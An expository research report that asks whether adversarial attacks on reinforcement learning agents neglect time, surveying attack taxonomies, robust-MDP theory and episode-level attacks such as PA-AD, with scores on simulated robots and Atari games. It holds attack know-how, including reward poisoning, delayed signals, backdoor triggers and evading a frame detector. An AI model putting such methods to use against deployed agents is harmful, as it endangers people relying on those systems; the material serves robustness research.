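# Is Time a Neglected Attack Surface in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning?

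## What is the time dimension of reinforcement learning, and how could an attacker use it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. After each action, the agent's surroundings change and it receives a number, called the reward, before acting again. Nobody tells it which action was right. It has to find a rule of behaviour that produces a large total reward over many steps. In deep reinforcement learning, this rule is a neural network. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists uses that include strategy games, driving cars, energy management, circuit design and navigating stratospheric balloons.

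A small, deliberate change to a neural network's input can make its output badly wrong. Adversarial reinforcement learning studies what happens when someone exploits this weakness, or any other, in an agent that acts over time, called the victim. Many of the attack methods come from image classification, where time plays no part. *STA* (2026), a paper on attacking driving agents, repeats a common complaint that attacks on agents still disturb each step independently.

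### States, rewards and values

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the environment is in some state *s*, the agent picks an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* and gives the agent a reward *r*. The new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.

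For example, an agent might start in Room 1 of a four-room corridor, where it can walk forward or leave by a side door. Leaving by the side door gives a reward of 5 and ends the episode (one run of the task from start to finish). In the other rooms, the agent can only walk forward. The first three forward moves give no reward, and the fourth, out of Room 4, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode.

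Ten is more than five, but it comes three steps later. To compare the two, reinforcement learning uses the return, the sum of rewards with later ones weighted down by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, walking forward from Room 1 is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the agent should walk. With γ = 0.5, the same walk is worth only 1.25, so the agent should take the side door. The best action therefore depends on both the size and the timing of the rewards.

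*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kevin Murphy's overview of the field, explains that γ can be read as giving the interaction a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore has an effective horizon of about ten steps, and one with γ = 0.99 has a horizon of about a hundred. Rewards and losses much further away hardly count. For example, at γ = 0.9, a loss of 10 fifty steps from now lowers the return from the present state by only about 0.05.

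The value of a state, V(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state under its policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action *a* in that state and then follows the policy. If the policy is to walk forward every time, the four rooms have values of 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10, while taking the side door has an action value of 5. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage, which measures how much better or worse an action is than what the policy would do. For the side door, it is 5 − 7.29 = −2.29.

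Each of these values follows from the next one along the corridor. That is the content of the Bellman equation, which for a fixed policy reads

V(s) = r + γV(s′),

with an average over the possible outcomes where chance plays a part. For the best possible policy, the corresponding equation for action values takes the best next action:

Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′).

With the equation, the agent can compute a state's value from one reward and the value of the next state, instead of summing rewards over the whole future. Each value depends on the next, so an error in the value of Room 4 spreads to Room 3, then Room 2, then Room 1, shrinking to γ times its size at each step.

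### Assigning credit

The agent does not usually know the layout of the corridor and has to learn these values by walking it. Q-learning, one of the basic methods, starts with a guess for every action value and corrects one of them after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and what one step of experience suggests. The learning rate η sets how much of that gap the agent closes at once. Suppose that every estimate starts at 0, that η = 1 and γ = 0.9, and that the agent walks the whole corridor four times. Its estimates for walking forward are then:

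| After walk | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

The reward's effect on the agent's estimates spreads back one room per walk. Murphy's overview works through a similar case, in which a reward of 1 spreads back as 0.9 and then 0.81 over successive episodes. With a lower learning rate of η = 0.5, the estimate for Room 1 after four walks is only about 0.46. This all assumes that the agent keeps walking down the corridor. If it tries the side door early on, it will rate that door at 5 and the corridor at 0, and will keep leaving by the side door unless it sometimes tries a random action.

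Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward. Pignatelli and colleagues trace it to Marvin Minsky in 1961 and define it as estimating, from experience, how much an action influences an outcome. This is hard in most tasks because feedback comes late and carries little information about its cause. They illustrate the problem with a small MDP in which the first action alone decides whether the agent gets its reward, so all later actions are equally good. Similarly, only the choice in Room 1 of the corridor matters, but the reward arrives when the agent leaves Room 4, and the one-step update credits that last move first. Pignatelli and colleagues treat the advantage as one of several measures of credit in current use, and warn that poor estimates can steer learning away from the best policy.

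Some methods learn faster. For example, an update that uses four rewards in a row instead of one would give Room 1 its value of 7.29 after a single walk. Many agents also keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which they learn repeatedly. This makes good use of scarce experience, but a corrupted step in the buffer can presumably do damage more than once.

### What an attacker can reach

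*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for an attacker: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) divides attacks on the environment more finely, by whether the attacker changes the state before the agent's action takes effect, how the action takes effect, or the resulting state.

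Observations are what the agent receives in place of the true state, such as a camera image. Falsifying an observation doesn't change the true state, so, as the survey by Schott and colleagues points out, a false observation at one step affects the future only if it changes the agent's decision at that step. If a doctored image in Room 1 sends the agent through the side door, the agent misses the 10. The same image in Room 3 has no effect because there is only one way to go. This holds for a memoryless policy, which uses only the current input. Designers often give agents some memory, either by feeding in the last few frames together or by using a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of the past. In an agent with memory, a false image could leave one decision unchanged and still affect a later one.

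Tampering with actions or dynamics, by contrast, changes where the agent ends up, whatever it believes. For example, the attacker might turn the steering wheel a little further than the agent intended or make the road more slippery. Even one change like this alters everything after it.

The same survey leaves rewards aside because a finished agent no longer uses them, but an attacker who alters them during training can change what the agent learns to do. In the corridor, if the attacker cuts the final reward from 10 to 6, walking from Room 1 is worth about 4.37, which is less than the side door's 5. The agent then learns to take the side door, even though the attacker changed nothing in Room 1.

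Neither survey has a separate heading for the timing of signals. If an attacker leaves the reward of 10 unchanged but delays it by four more steps while the episode continues, the walk is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.78, and the side door is again the better choice. A delay like this could be classed under rewards, observations or dynamics, depending on what arrives late, so the lack of a separate heading does little on its own to show that timing is neglected.

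Attacks also differ in whether they happen during or after training. Poisoning tampers with what the agent learns from. Other attacks disturb a trained agent in use, when its policy no longer changes. This distinction is standard across machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by five dimensions, including the stage of the life cycle, according to the OECD's summary.

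An attacker's options also depend on what it knows about the victim. With white-box access, the attacker has the victim's network and its parameters, and can calculate directly which small change to an input will do the most harm. The simplest method needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With black-box access, the attacker sees only what the victim does. It can query the victim repeatedly, which takes hundreds to thousands of queries by the estimates in the survey by Schott and colleagues. It can also build an imitation of the victim, attack that, and hope the same attack works on the victim. Or it can train an attacking agent by reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation beforehand but little during the attack. Speed matters in practice because a car's controller, for example, will move on to the next frame before an attacker can run a thousand queries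 on the current one.

### Seven uses of time

If an image classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the error doesn't affect the next image it receives. In reinforcement learning, an agent's error leads it to a different state, which changes what it observes, the actions it takes and the rewards it earns. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) make this contrast in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* and add that disturbances can compound over an episode.

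They need not, however. In the same paper, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. On open ground, where many nearby states lead to similar futures, an attacker can wipe out almost everything the agent sees and the agent can still recover. If the attacker does the same on the bridge, crossing becomes virtually impossible, however long the agent has trained. Time gives the attacker chances to do harm and the agent chances to recover, and the effect of an attack depends largely on which of them the task favours.

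An attacker can put this structure to use in at least seven ways:

- Looking ahead: the attacker picks a disturbance now for the position in which it will leave the victim several steps later, even if it costs the victim little at once.
- Choosing the moment: the attacker waits for the few steps at which a wrong action is most costly, such as those on the bridge, and leaves the others alone.
- Consistency between steps: the attacker keeps each disturbance close to the one before, as in *CIVA* (2026), an attack on agents that see through a camera, where smoother sequences come at a slight cost in strength.
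- Delay: the attacker lets a genuine observation, action or reward through unaltered, but late.
- Credit assignment: the attacker tampers with training so that the agent credits or blames the wrong earlier action for what it receives.
- Separating trigger from effect: the attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal sets off, and arranges for the harm to come well after the signal has gone.
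- Misleading a planner: some agents use a model of the environment to simulate possible futures before they act, and the attacker corrupts what they foresee.

A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can get at it. The claim that time is a neglected part of that surface applies to each of these seven separately, and it could easily be true of some and false of others. It also depends on how neglect is measured. The number of papers is a weak measure, because a handful of studies on delay would be too few if delays badly harmed agents' performance and plenty if they had little effect. Better measures are how much more harm an attack does when it uses time, compared with an equally strong attack that doesn't, and whether the tests researchers routinely run on a supposedly robust agent would catch the difference.

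## Do most attacks treat each time step on its own, and why?

Several papers say that most attacks treat each time step on its own, though they mean different things by it. In *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) discuss robust training, which prepares an agent for attack by disturbing it while it learns. They write that earlier methods typically study only noise introduced "independently across time". In their example, an attacker can make the wind blow hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next, which real wind seldom does. An agent that trains against such gusts may become needlessly cautious.

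He, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* that gradient attacks, which calculate the most harmful small change to an input, are based only on the current step. They say that attacks trained by reinforcement learning do better because they take future rewards into account, but that these attacks still don't account for the attacker's own earlier perturbations.

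*STA* makes the broadest claim, that attacks on agents work step by step and largely ignore long-term dependencies. Yet its preceding sentence describes the more advanced of these attacks as sequential decision-making. These descriptions are hard to reconcile, since an attacker that solves a sequential decision problem chooses each perturbation partly for its later effects. All three papers also introduce a new method, which is a reason to stress what older methods lack.

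### Three kinds of independence

An attack can treat steps independently in at least three ways:

- In its constraint: the limit on a perturbation at one step takes no account of the perturbations at other steps. The usual form is a per-step budget, a limit ε on the size of each single perturbation that stays the same throughout the episode.
- In its objective: the attacker judges each perturbation by its immediate effect, usually by how much it changes the victim's current choice of action.
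- In its generation: the attacker computes each perturbation without using the earlier ones.

Liang and colleagues criticize the constraint, while He and colleagues criticize the objective of gradient attacks and the way trained attacks are generated. *STA* does not distinguish among these criticisms.

An attack can have an independent constraint without an independent objective. Suppose a delivery robot is moving along a path with a wide strip of gravel one metre to its left and a drop two metres to its right. The attacker can push it sideways by up to one metre at each step, and for two steps the robot doesn't steer back. The robot loses 2 points for each step on gravel and 10 for going over the drop. An attacker who considers only the immediate loss pushes the robot onto the gravel and keeps it there, for a total loss of 4. An attacker who considers the whole episode, under the same limit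 at each step, pushes the robot to the right twice. The first push causes no loss, but the second sends the robot over the drop, for a total loss of 10.

Some attackers fall in between. They use the victim's own value estimates to judge where a push will leave the robot. These estimates look ahead, but they assume that the robot will carry on undisturbed, and an undisturbed robot is safe one metre to the right of its path. These attackers are still myopic because they don't anticipate their own next push, so they choose the gravel too.

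In their definitions, Liang and colleagues distinguish the attacker's limit, which is fixed at each step, from its aim, which is to reduce the reward of the whole episode. They cite five earlier papers as examples of the fixed limit. At least two of these present attacks that Schott and colleagues classify as driven by long-term reward.

An attacker often loses nothing by generating each perturbation independently. If the victim has a fixed, memoryless policy, the attacker can treat it as part of the environment and so faces an ordinary MDP, in which the current state is enough to choose the best action. An attacker that sees the full state and has only a per-step budget therefore gains nothing in principle by remembering its past perturbations. It needs that memory if the victim also has a memory, if part of the state is hidden, or if the constraint links one perturbation to the next. For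 example, if each push on the robot could differ from the last by at most half a metre, the attacker would have to know what the last push was. An attack by He and colleagues does use the history, but it beat the existing reward-based attack by only about 3%, and some of that gain may come from other changes made at the same time.

### Counting the attacks

Schott and colleagues end their review of attacks with a table of 56 named methods, counting two variants of the fast gradient method as one. They sort the methods by objective, with 37 aiming at an immediate change in the victim's behaviour and 19 at a longer-term reward. They don't sort them by constraint or generation, so the totals below are this report's own count, based on the survey's descriptions.

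Three of the 56 methods change the environment once for the whole episode, for example by adding an obstacle or altering the friction. The count excludes them because they involve no step-by-step choices. For each of the other 53, it records whether the limit at one step depends on other steps, whether the attack accounts for anything beyond the victim's current decision, and whether each perturbation is computed separately. It also separates attacks developed for agents from general attacks on classifiers, which the survey includes because they can be used against an agent.

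| Treats each step on its own in | All attacks (53) | Attacks on classifiers (30) | Attacks developed for agents (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 52 | 30 | 22 |
| Objective | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| Generation | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| All three | 34 | 30 | 4 |

A few attacks were hard to classify. The look-ahead action space attack plans its perturbations for several steps together, and Wu and colleagues describe it as spreading one budget unevenly over those steps, so it counts as an exception on all three tests. It is the only exception on constraint. The survey puts the enchanting attack in its short-term group, but the attack predicts future states and steers the victim towards the worst, so here it counts as looking ahead. Two attacks evaluate a perturbation by its immediate effect but build on earlier perturbations. One carries momentum from step to step, and the other starts its search from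 the best perturbations for the previous frame. A similarly named classifier attack also uses momentum, but only between repeated calculations on a single image.

The answer depends heavily on which attacks are counted. About two thirds of the whole list treat each step entirely on its own, but only 4 of the 23 attacks developed for agents do. Of those 23, 17 have objectives that extend beyond the current decision, and 6 do not. Three of the 17 rely on the victim's value estimates and are myopic in the same way as the robot's attacker above. Grouping them with the 6 would bring that number to 9, still a minority.

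The complaint about constraints is much better supported, holding in 22 of 23 cases. The survey also describes five other methods, which choose when to attack and so leave some time steps unattacked. Even if all five counted as exceptions, the complaint would still hold in 22 of 28 cases. The complaint about generation is also largely true, but it matters less, for the reason given above.

This counts methods, not how often people use them. A gradient attack that needs little compute and appears in a hundred papers counts once, as does an elaborate attack that nobody has tried again. Because the survey leaves out rewards, the count doesn't cover attacks that tamper with credit assignment.

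The October 2025 survey by Wu and colleagues is harder to use in this way because its summary table has no column for time. The table covers 24 papers and records whether each attack targets states, actions, rewards or the model, what the attacker knows, and whether the attack happens during or after training. At least two of the papers aren't about attacks. One proposes a way of giving agents more frequent rewards, and the other analyses how well a type of learning copes with noise. Wu and colleagues do note that an attack on an agent may take several steps to show its effect, which makes attacks harder to design and evaluate. They also describe the look-ahead attack and an attack that delays rewards, but a reader interested in time would have to go through the entries one by one to find the relevant material.

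### Methods taken from image classification

The history of the field explains much of this. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, presented their work as the first to use adversarial examples against a trained agent in operation. They took their method, the fast gradient sign method, directly from image classification. It computes the perturbation

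η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where *x* is the input, θ stands for the network's parameters, *y* is the desired output and *J* is a loss that measures how far the network's output is from *y*. The gradient shows which way to change each pixel to increase the loss, and the attacker changes every pixel by ε in that direction.

Unlike an image, an agent's observation has no correct label to serve as *y*, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the victim already plays well and used its preferred action as the label. The attack therefore pushes the victim away from whatever it was about to do. The formula includes neither the reward nor the next state, so the attack doesn't distinguish a harmless change of action from a disastrous one.

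The method treats frames that arrive at different times as parts of a single input. The victims received the last four frames of the game stacked together so that they could see movement, and the formula as written takes the gradient over the whole stack. The attacker therefore alters three frames that the victim has already received, and may alter the same frame differently at each of the four steps in which it appears. An attacker who controls only the camera couldn't do this, because they can't change a frame that the camera has already delivered.

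The attack nevertheless worked very well in tests on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) against agents trained with three different algorithms. In many cases, a perturbation of ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small is lost when the image is stored in the usual 8-bit format. Given these results, there was little immediate need for an attacker that could plan. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), which appeared a few months later, used the same gradient method on agents playing Pong.

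### Cost and shared benchmarks

Huang and colleagues said they chose this method because it takes little computation, and researchers doing exploratory work often accept a somewhat weaker attack in return. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), an early survey of attacks on deep learning, gives the same explanation for the first two studies on agents. Reinforcement learning already takes a lot of computation, so both studies used an attack that needs only one calculation per input.

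Planning ahead makes an attack need more computation. Schott and colleagues list two passes for the simplest gradient attack, but tens of backward passes per step for the look-ahead attack, which also needs a copy of the environment that the attacker can reset to any state. A trained attacker needs only one forward pass per step, but it has to be trained first.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A single-gradient attack therefore takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per step, while a trained attacker takes about one. Training the attacker also takes about three per step, not counting the computation needed to run the environment, so a trained attacker saves computation only after it has attacked for 1.5 times as many steps as it trained. After a million steps of training, that is 1.5 million steps of attack. Huang and colleagues averaged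 each result over ten episodes, too few for a trained attacker to save computation. Saving computation is a much weaker reason to avoid training an attacker when testing whether a car is safe to put on the road.

Shared benchmarks help to preserve the per-step budget, because anyone who wants to compare a new attack or defence with published results has to use the same values of ε. Liang and colleagues tested their agents on five simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator (Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), using what they call the commonly adopted value of ε for each. They object to the per-step convention, but they kept it and added a second limit on how much a perturbation may change between steps.

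Testing attacks mainly on games like Pong will probably also lead researchers to underestimate the value of planning. Nine of the 24 papers in the table by Wu and colleagues use Atari games, and seven of those include Pong. In Pong, a badly timed move loses a point almost at once, and then a new rally begins, so an attacker that considers only the next action can do most of the possible damage. The score also can't fall below −21, so if a simple attack already makes the agent lose every point, a better attack can't lower the score further.

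### Rectangularity

Another reason is mathematical and predates attacks on deep reinforcement learning. In a robust MDP, the agent knows only that the probabilities of moving from one state to another lie within some set. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case outcome, as if a hostile "nature" chose the probabilities. An attacker who can disturb the environment within fixed limits plays the role of nature.

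Most work on robust MDPs assumes rectangularity: nature's choice in one state places no restriction on its choice in any other. In the strictest version, nature also chooses separately for each action. The worst-case value then satisfies a modified Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ minₚ Σ p(s′) [r + γV(s′)],

where *p* ranges over the probabilities that nature may choose for state *s* and action *a*, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The agent picks the best action, nature picks the worst probabilities for it, and the rest of the future enters only through V(s′). This works because nature's choice now uses up nothing that it might want later. Schott and colleagues trace the resulting algorithms to two papers of 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

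The equation also gives a practical way to find the values, which is to put any guess for V into the right-hand side and repeat with each result. If two guesses differ by at most *d* in every state, the results differ by at most γ*d*, so with γ below 1 the error shrinks at every round. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that no update that shrinks the error in this way exists for non-rectangular sets.

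Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) studied a weaker version, in which nature's choices for different actions in the same state may be linked. According to *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024), a review of the field, nature sees the agent's action before choosing in the strict version, but must commit beforehand in the weaker one, which can make it worthwhile for the agent to choose its actions partly at random. Neither version allows nature's choices in different states to be linked.

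To see what goes wrong without that separation, suppose an agent has to cross two bridges and earns 10 for each, with no discounting. A storm at a bridge wipes out the reward there. If nature may send a storm to each bridge, the worst total is 0, and the equation finds it easily. If nature has only one storm, the worst total is 10, but the second bridge is worth 0 if the storm is still to come and 10 if it has already struck. An equation that gives each state one number can't express this, and using 0 for the second bridge would wrongly give a worst total of 0 instead of 10.

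Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012) examined this kind of limit in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*. They objected that earlier studies all left uncertainties in different states uncoupled, which amounts to preparing for every state to go wrong at once. Their formula shows how unlikely that can be. If each of 100 states independently has a 5% chance of departing from its expected behaviour, then with 99% probability no more than 13 of them will. This is a good argument about accidents, but it is weaker against an attacker, who would disturb all 100 states unless something prevented it.

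The difficulty of the coupled problem depends on when nature chooses. If it chooses during the episode, Mannor and colleagues solve the problem by adding the number of remaining disturbances to the state. In the example, the second bridge becomes two states, worth 0 if the storm is still to come and 10 if it is over. A storm at the first bridge then leaves the agent 0 + 10, and a storm at the second leaves it 10 + 0, so the worst case is correctly 10. The extra computation grows only in proportion to the number of disturbances allowed.

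If nature has to fix the disturbed states in advance, this no longer works. Suppose chance sends the agent along one of two roads. Nature could block whichever road the agent is on if it chose along the way, but when it chooses beforehand it has to give up one road to block the other, so nobody can work out the worst case for each road separately. Mannor and colleagues proved that finding the best policy here is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. With 50 states and 10 disturbances, there are about 10 billion combinations. The problem becomes tractable again if only the rewards are uncertain.

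When the links between states are arbitrary, finding the best robust policy is strongly NP-hard, a result that *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) credits Wiesemann and colleagues with proving. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that even finding the worst case for a fixed policy, which is the problem facing someone who attacks a trained agent, can be that hard. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) adds that computing an approximate answer is also NP-hard.

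In 2016, Mannor and colleagues found a middle ground by generalising the storm example to what they called k-rectangularity. Roughly, nature's remaining options in a state must form one of at most *k* sets, whatever has happened elsewhere, and the agent can then keep track of which one applies. But Grand-Clément argues in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that rectangularity is close to the weakest assumption under which the ordinary state-by-state method works, so there may be little room to relax it further.

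A per-step budget is the attacker's version of rectangularity, since what the attacker does in one state never reduces what it may do in the next. Rectangularity makes it feasible to compute the worst attack over a whole episode, which helps explain why independent constraints are so common in the theory of robust training. It can't explain independent objectives, because a researcher who can feasibly compute the worst attack over an episode has less reason to settle for a one-step objective. Rectangularity probably isn't the source of the per-step budget in attacks on deep networks either. Huang and colleagues took theirs from computer vision and didn't mention robust MDPs.

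The hardness results also matter more for defenders than for attackers, because a defender who wants a guarantee has to know the worst case, while an attacker only has to do enough damage. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can receive the relevant history as an extra input and learn to use it, though it may not find the best attack. If the total number of attacked steps is limited, that history is a single number. If the limit is on how much each perturbation may differ from the last, the history is the entire previous perturbation, which is 28,224 numbers for the Atari agents of Huang and colleagues. Training such an attacker takes more computation but doesn't require solving an NP-hard problem.

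## What does an attacker gain by planning over the whole episode?

Suppose an agent makes two moves, with no discounting. On the first move, it can go left for a reward of 5 or right for a reward of 3. If it went left, the second move earns 12, unless an attacker tricks it into an action that earns only 1. If it went right, the second move earns 10 whatever the attacker does. Without an attack, the agent goes left and earns 17 in total.

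An attacker who can mislead the agent at both moves might aim for the smallest immediate reward and send the agent right, because 3 is less than 5. An attacker who consults the agent's action values also sends it right, because those values are 17 for left and 13 for right. An attacker who pushes the agent away from its preferred action, as Huang and colleagues did, does the same. All three leave the agent with 13, because once it has gone right, attacking the second move can't lower its reward. An attacker who plans lets the agent go left, as it was going to anyway, and attacks only the second move, which leaves the agent with 6.

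A little algebra shows where the difference comes from. Let V(s) be the undisturbed value of a state, W(s) the return the agent can still expect there under the best possible attack, and D(s) = V(s) − W(s) the damage the attacker can still do. Among the actions it can bring about, the best attacker picks the one with the lowest r + γW(s′), which is the same as the lowest

Q(s, a) − γD(s′).

For left this is 17 − 11 = 6, and for right it is 13 − 0 = 13. An attacker who relies on the agent's action values leaves out the second term. The omission makes no difference if every available action leads to a state where the attacker can do equal damage later. Planning helps when some states are much more exposed than others and the attacker can get the agent into them. In the example, it helps for any γ above about 0.22. Below that, the second move is discounted too heavily to justify waiting for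 it.

In *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) use similarly small problems to prove that two common kinds of attack are not always the strongest possible. One kind makes the victim's best action less likely, and the other makes its worst action more likely.

### The attacker's own MDP

Finding the best attack over a whole episode turns out to be an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Suppose the victim has a fixed, memoryless policy π. The attacker sees the true state *s* and shows the victim a false state *ŝ* from some permitted set B(s). The victim takes action *a* with probability π(a | ŝ), and the environment moves on from the true state. The probability of reaching *s′* is then

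P(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) p(s′ | s, a),

which depends only on the current state and the attacker's current choice. The same goes for the expected reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, spell out what follows. The attacker has an MDP of its own, with the same states as the victim's. Its actions are the false observations, and its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. A large penalty rules out false observations outside B(s).

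A year earlier, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, had given the Bellman equation for the victim's value under the strongest attack:

W(s) = min Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σ p(s′ | s, a) [r + γW(s′)],

where the minimum is over the permitted false states *ŝ* and the second sum is over next states. They proved that applying the equation repeatedly converges to the right values from any starting guess. As with rectangularity in robust MDPs, this works because a perturbation now uses up nothing the attacker may want later.

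In a finite MDP with discounting, some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, so some optimal attacker needs no memory. No matter how the victim reached state *s*, the attacker can choose from the same false observations, with the same consequences, so the worst it can do from there is always W(s).

The 2020 paper assumed that attackers were memoryless and left the rest to future work. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proved that no attack does better than the best memoryless one, and extended the result beyond false observations. The attacker can intervene at four moments in each step: when the environment enters a state, when the victim receives its observation, when the victim's action reaches the environment, and when the reward comes back. The attacker remembers what has happened within the step,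 since this can affect which changes it may make next, and forgets it when the step ends. Each of the victim's steps counts as four for the attacker, so the attacker's discount factor is γ to the power of ¼. If the rewards take only finitely many values, standard planning methods find the best attack in time polynomial in the size of the original problem.

McMahan and colleagues tested attackers that plan over the whole episode on a 10 × 10 grid, where the victim has 20 steps to reach a goal and earns 1 point for every step spent there. It loses 20 points for entering a lava cell. Without an attack, the victim scores 3. The attacker could act only in two corner regions, but the best attack on observations brought the score down to −100, and the best attack on actions brought it down to −160. Moving the victim itself did less damage, even though it looks like the most powerful option. It only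 brought the score down to 0, because the victim walked straight out of any lava it landed in. The experiment had no short-sighted attacker for comparison, so these numbers don't measure what planning adds.

These gains don't depend on neural networks making mistakes. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave the victim an exact table of the best actions instead of a network. Shifting the victim's apparent position by one cell was enough to make it walk into a trap repeatedly and never reach its target.

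### What an attacker has to remember

The argument breaks down when something from the past changes what the attacker can do now or what will follow from it. With a fixed victim and a fully visible state, there are three main ways for this to happen:

- The victim has a memory. McMahan and colleagues show that it is then enough for the attacker to remember as much history as the victim uses.
- The attacker's limit connects the steps, either because they share one budget or because each perturbation has to stay close to the last.
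- A detector is watching. If it raises an alarm after three suspicious frames out of ten, the attacker has to know which recent frames looked suspicious.

Once the attacker adds the missing information to the state, the same argument applies, and the attacker doesn't need the rest of its history.

An attacker may also need to remember past observations. A single frame of Pong doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so an attacker who sees only the screen needs earlier frames too. This isn't a reason to remember past perturbations, and the distinction matters when judging attacks that use both.

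Memory is probably more useful to the victim than to the attacker, because the victim can no longer rely on its current observation. But if the victim starts using memory, the attacker has a reason to use it too.

### Learning the attack

Even a polynomial-time solution is impractical when the states are images, because the number of possible images is astronomical, so in practice the attacker has to learn. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network as the attacker, using the same kind of algorithm that trained the victim. The attacker runs the victim repeatedly, receives the negative of the victim's reward, and gradually finds perturbations that lower the victim's total reward. It doesn't need access to the internals of the victim's network.

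This attacker has to choose a change for every number in the victim's input, which is difficult when the input is large. The simulated robot Hopper has 11 input numbers and Ant has 111, but a typical Atari agent has 28,224. Sun and colleagues describe a workaround from a 2021 paper by Russo and Proutiere, who reduced the images to a small set of features and then trained an attacker on those. Choosing the features takes expert knowledge of the task, which may not be available.

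Sun and colleagues' attack, PA-AD, splits the work between a "director" and an "actor". The director learns by reinforcement learning which action the victim should take next, and the actor uses the gradient of the victim's network to find a perturbation that produces that action. If the victim always takes its top-ranked action, the director has at most 18 options in an Atari game. Choosing among actions rather than images doesn't weaken the attack, because the environment responds only to the victim's action, not to the image that caused it. For victims that choose partly at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the perturbation budget allows.

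Sun and colleagues prove that the best director, paired with a perfect actor, gives the strongest possible attack. Neither is perfect in their experiments, because the actor takes a single gradient step and the director may learn a mediocre plan. PA-AD's simpler search also requires white-box access, which the attack by Zhang and colleagues does not need.

### How much planning adds in tests

The table gives the average scores that Sun and colleagues measured over 50 episodes on four simulated robots. Every attack on a given robot had the same per-step budget. The first two attacks are short-sighted. One changes the victim's action as much as possible, and the other lowers an estimate of the victim's action value. The last two are trained to minimise the return of the whole episode.

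| Robot | No attack | Greatest change of action | Lowest action value | Attack by Zhang and colleagues | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

An attacker often gains more by switching from the first short-sighted attack to the second than by planning. On Walker, the switch lowers the victim's score by another 1,533 points, and the better of the two planners lowers it by only 532 more. The two gains are similar on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The gain from planning is clearly larger only on Ant, at 2,848 points against 1,491 for the switch.

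The scores below zero reflect a different kind of failure. Zhang and colleagues (2021) report that on Ant and HalfCheetah, the strongest earlier attack made the robot stop, while the learned attack made it move in the wrong direction. For a real machine, this difference could matter more than the scores suggest.

PA-AD's advantage is less consistent on Atari. Sun and colleagues tested 13 combinations of game and victim, and PA-AD brought the score lowest in all of them. In Road Runner, one victim scored 46,278 without an attack, 17,012 when the attack only discouraged its best action, and 0 under PA-AD. In Seaquest, however, the victim scored 2,304 under PA-AD and 2,337 under the best short-sighted attack on the same type of victim, a difference well within the noise.

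In theory, the attack by Zhang and colleagues has the same optimum as PA-AD, but it barely worked on Atari, leaving the Road Runner victim with 43,615 points and a Pong victim with 20 out of 21. Both planners trained for the same number of steps, so Zhang's attack probably did poorly because it had far too many pixels to search over. A tester who tried only that attack could easily conclude that planning is useless against agents that play from images.

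Using the victim's own action values to look ahead didn't reliably help either. In six of the seven games where Sun and colleagues could test it, it did less damage than discouraging the best action. Perhaps a very small perturbation can more easily turn the victim away from its preferred action than make it take one particular bad action. In 12 of the 13 combinations, the perturbations were smaller than one step on the usual 8-bit brightness scale.

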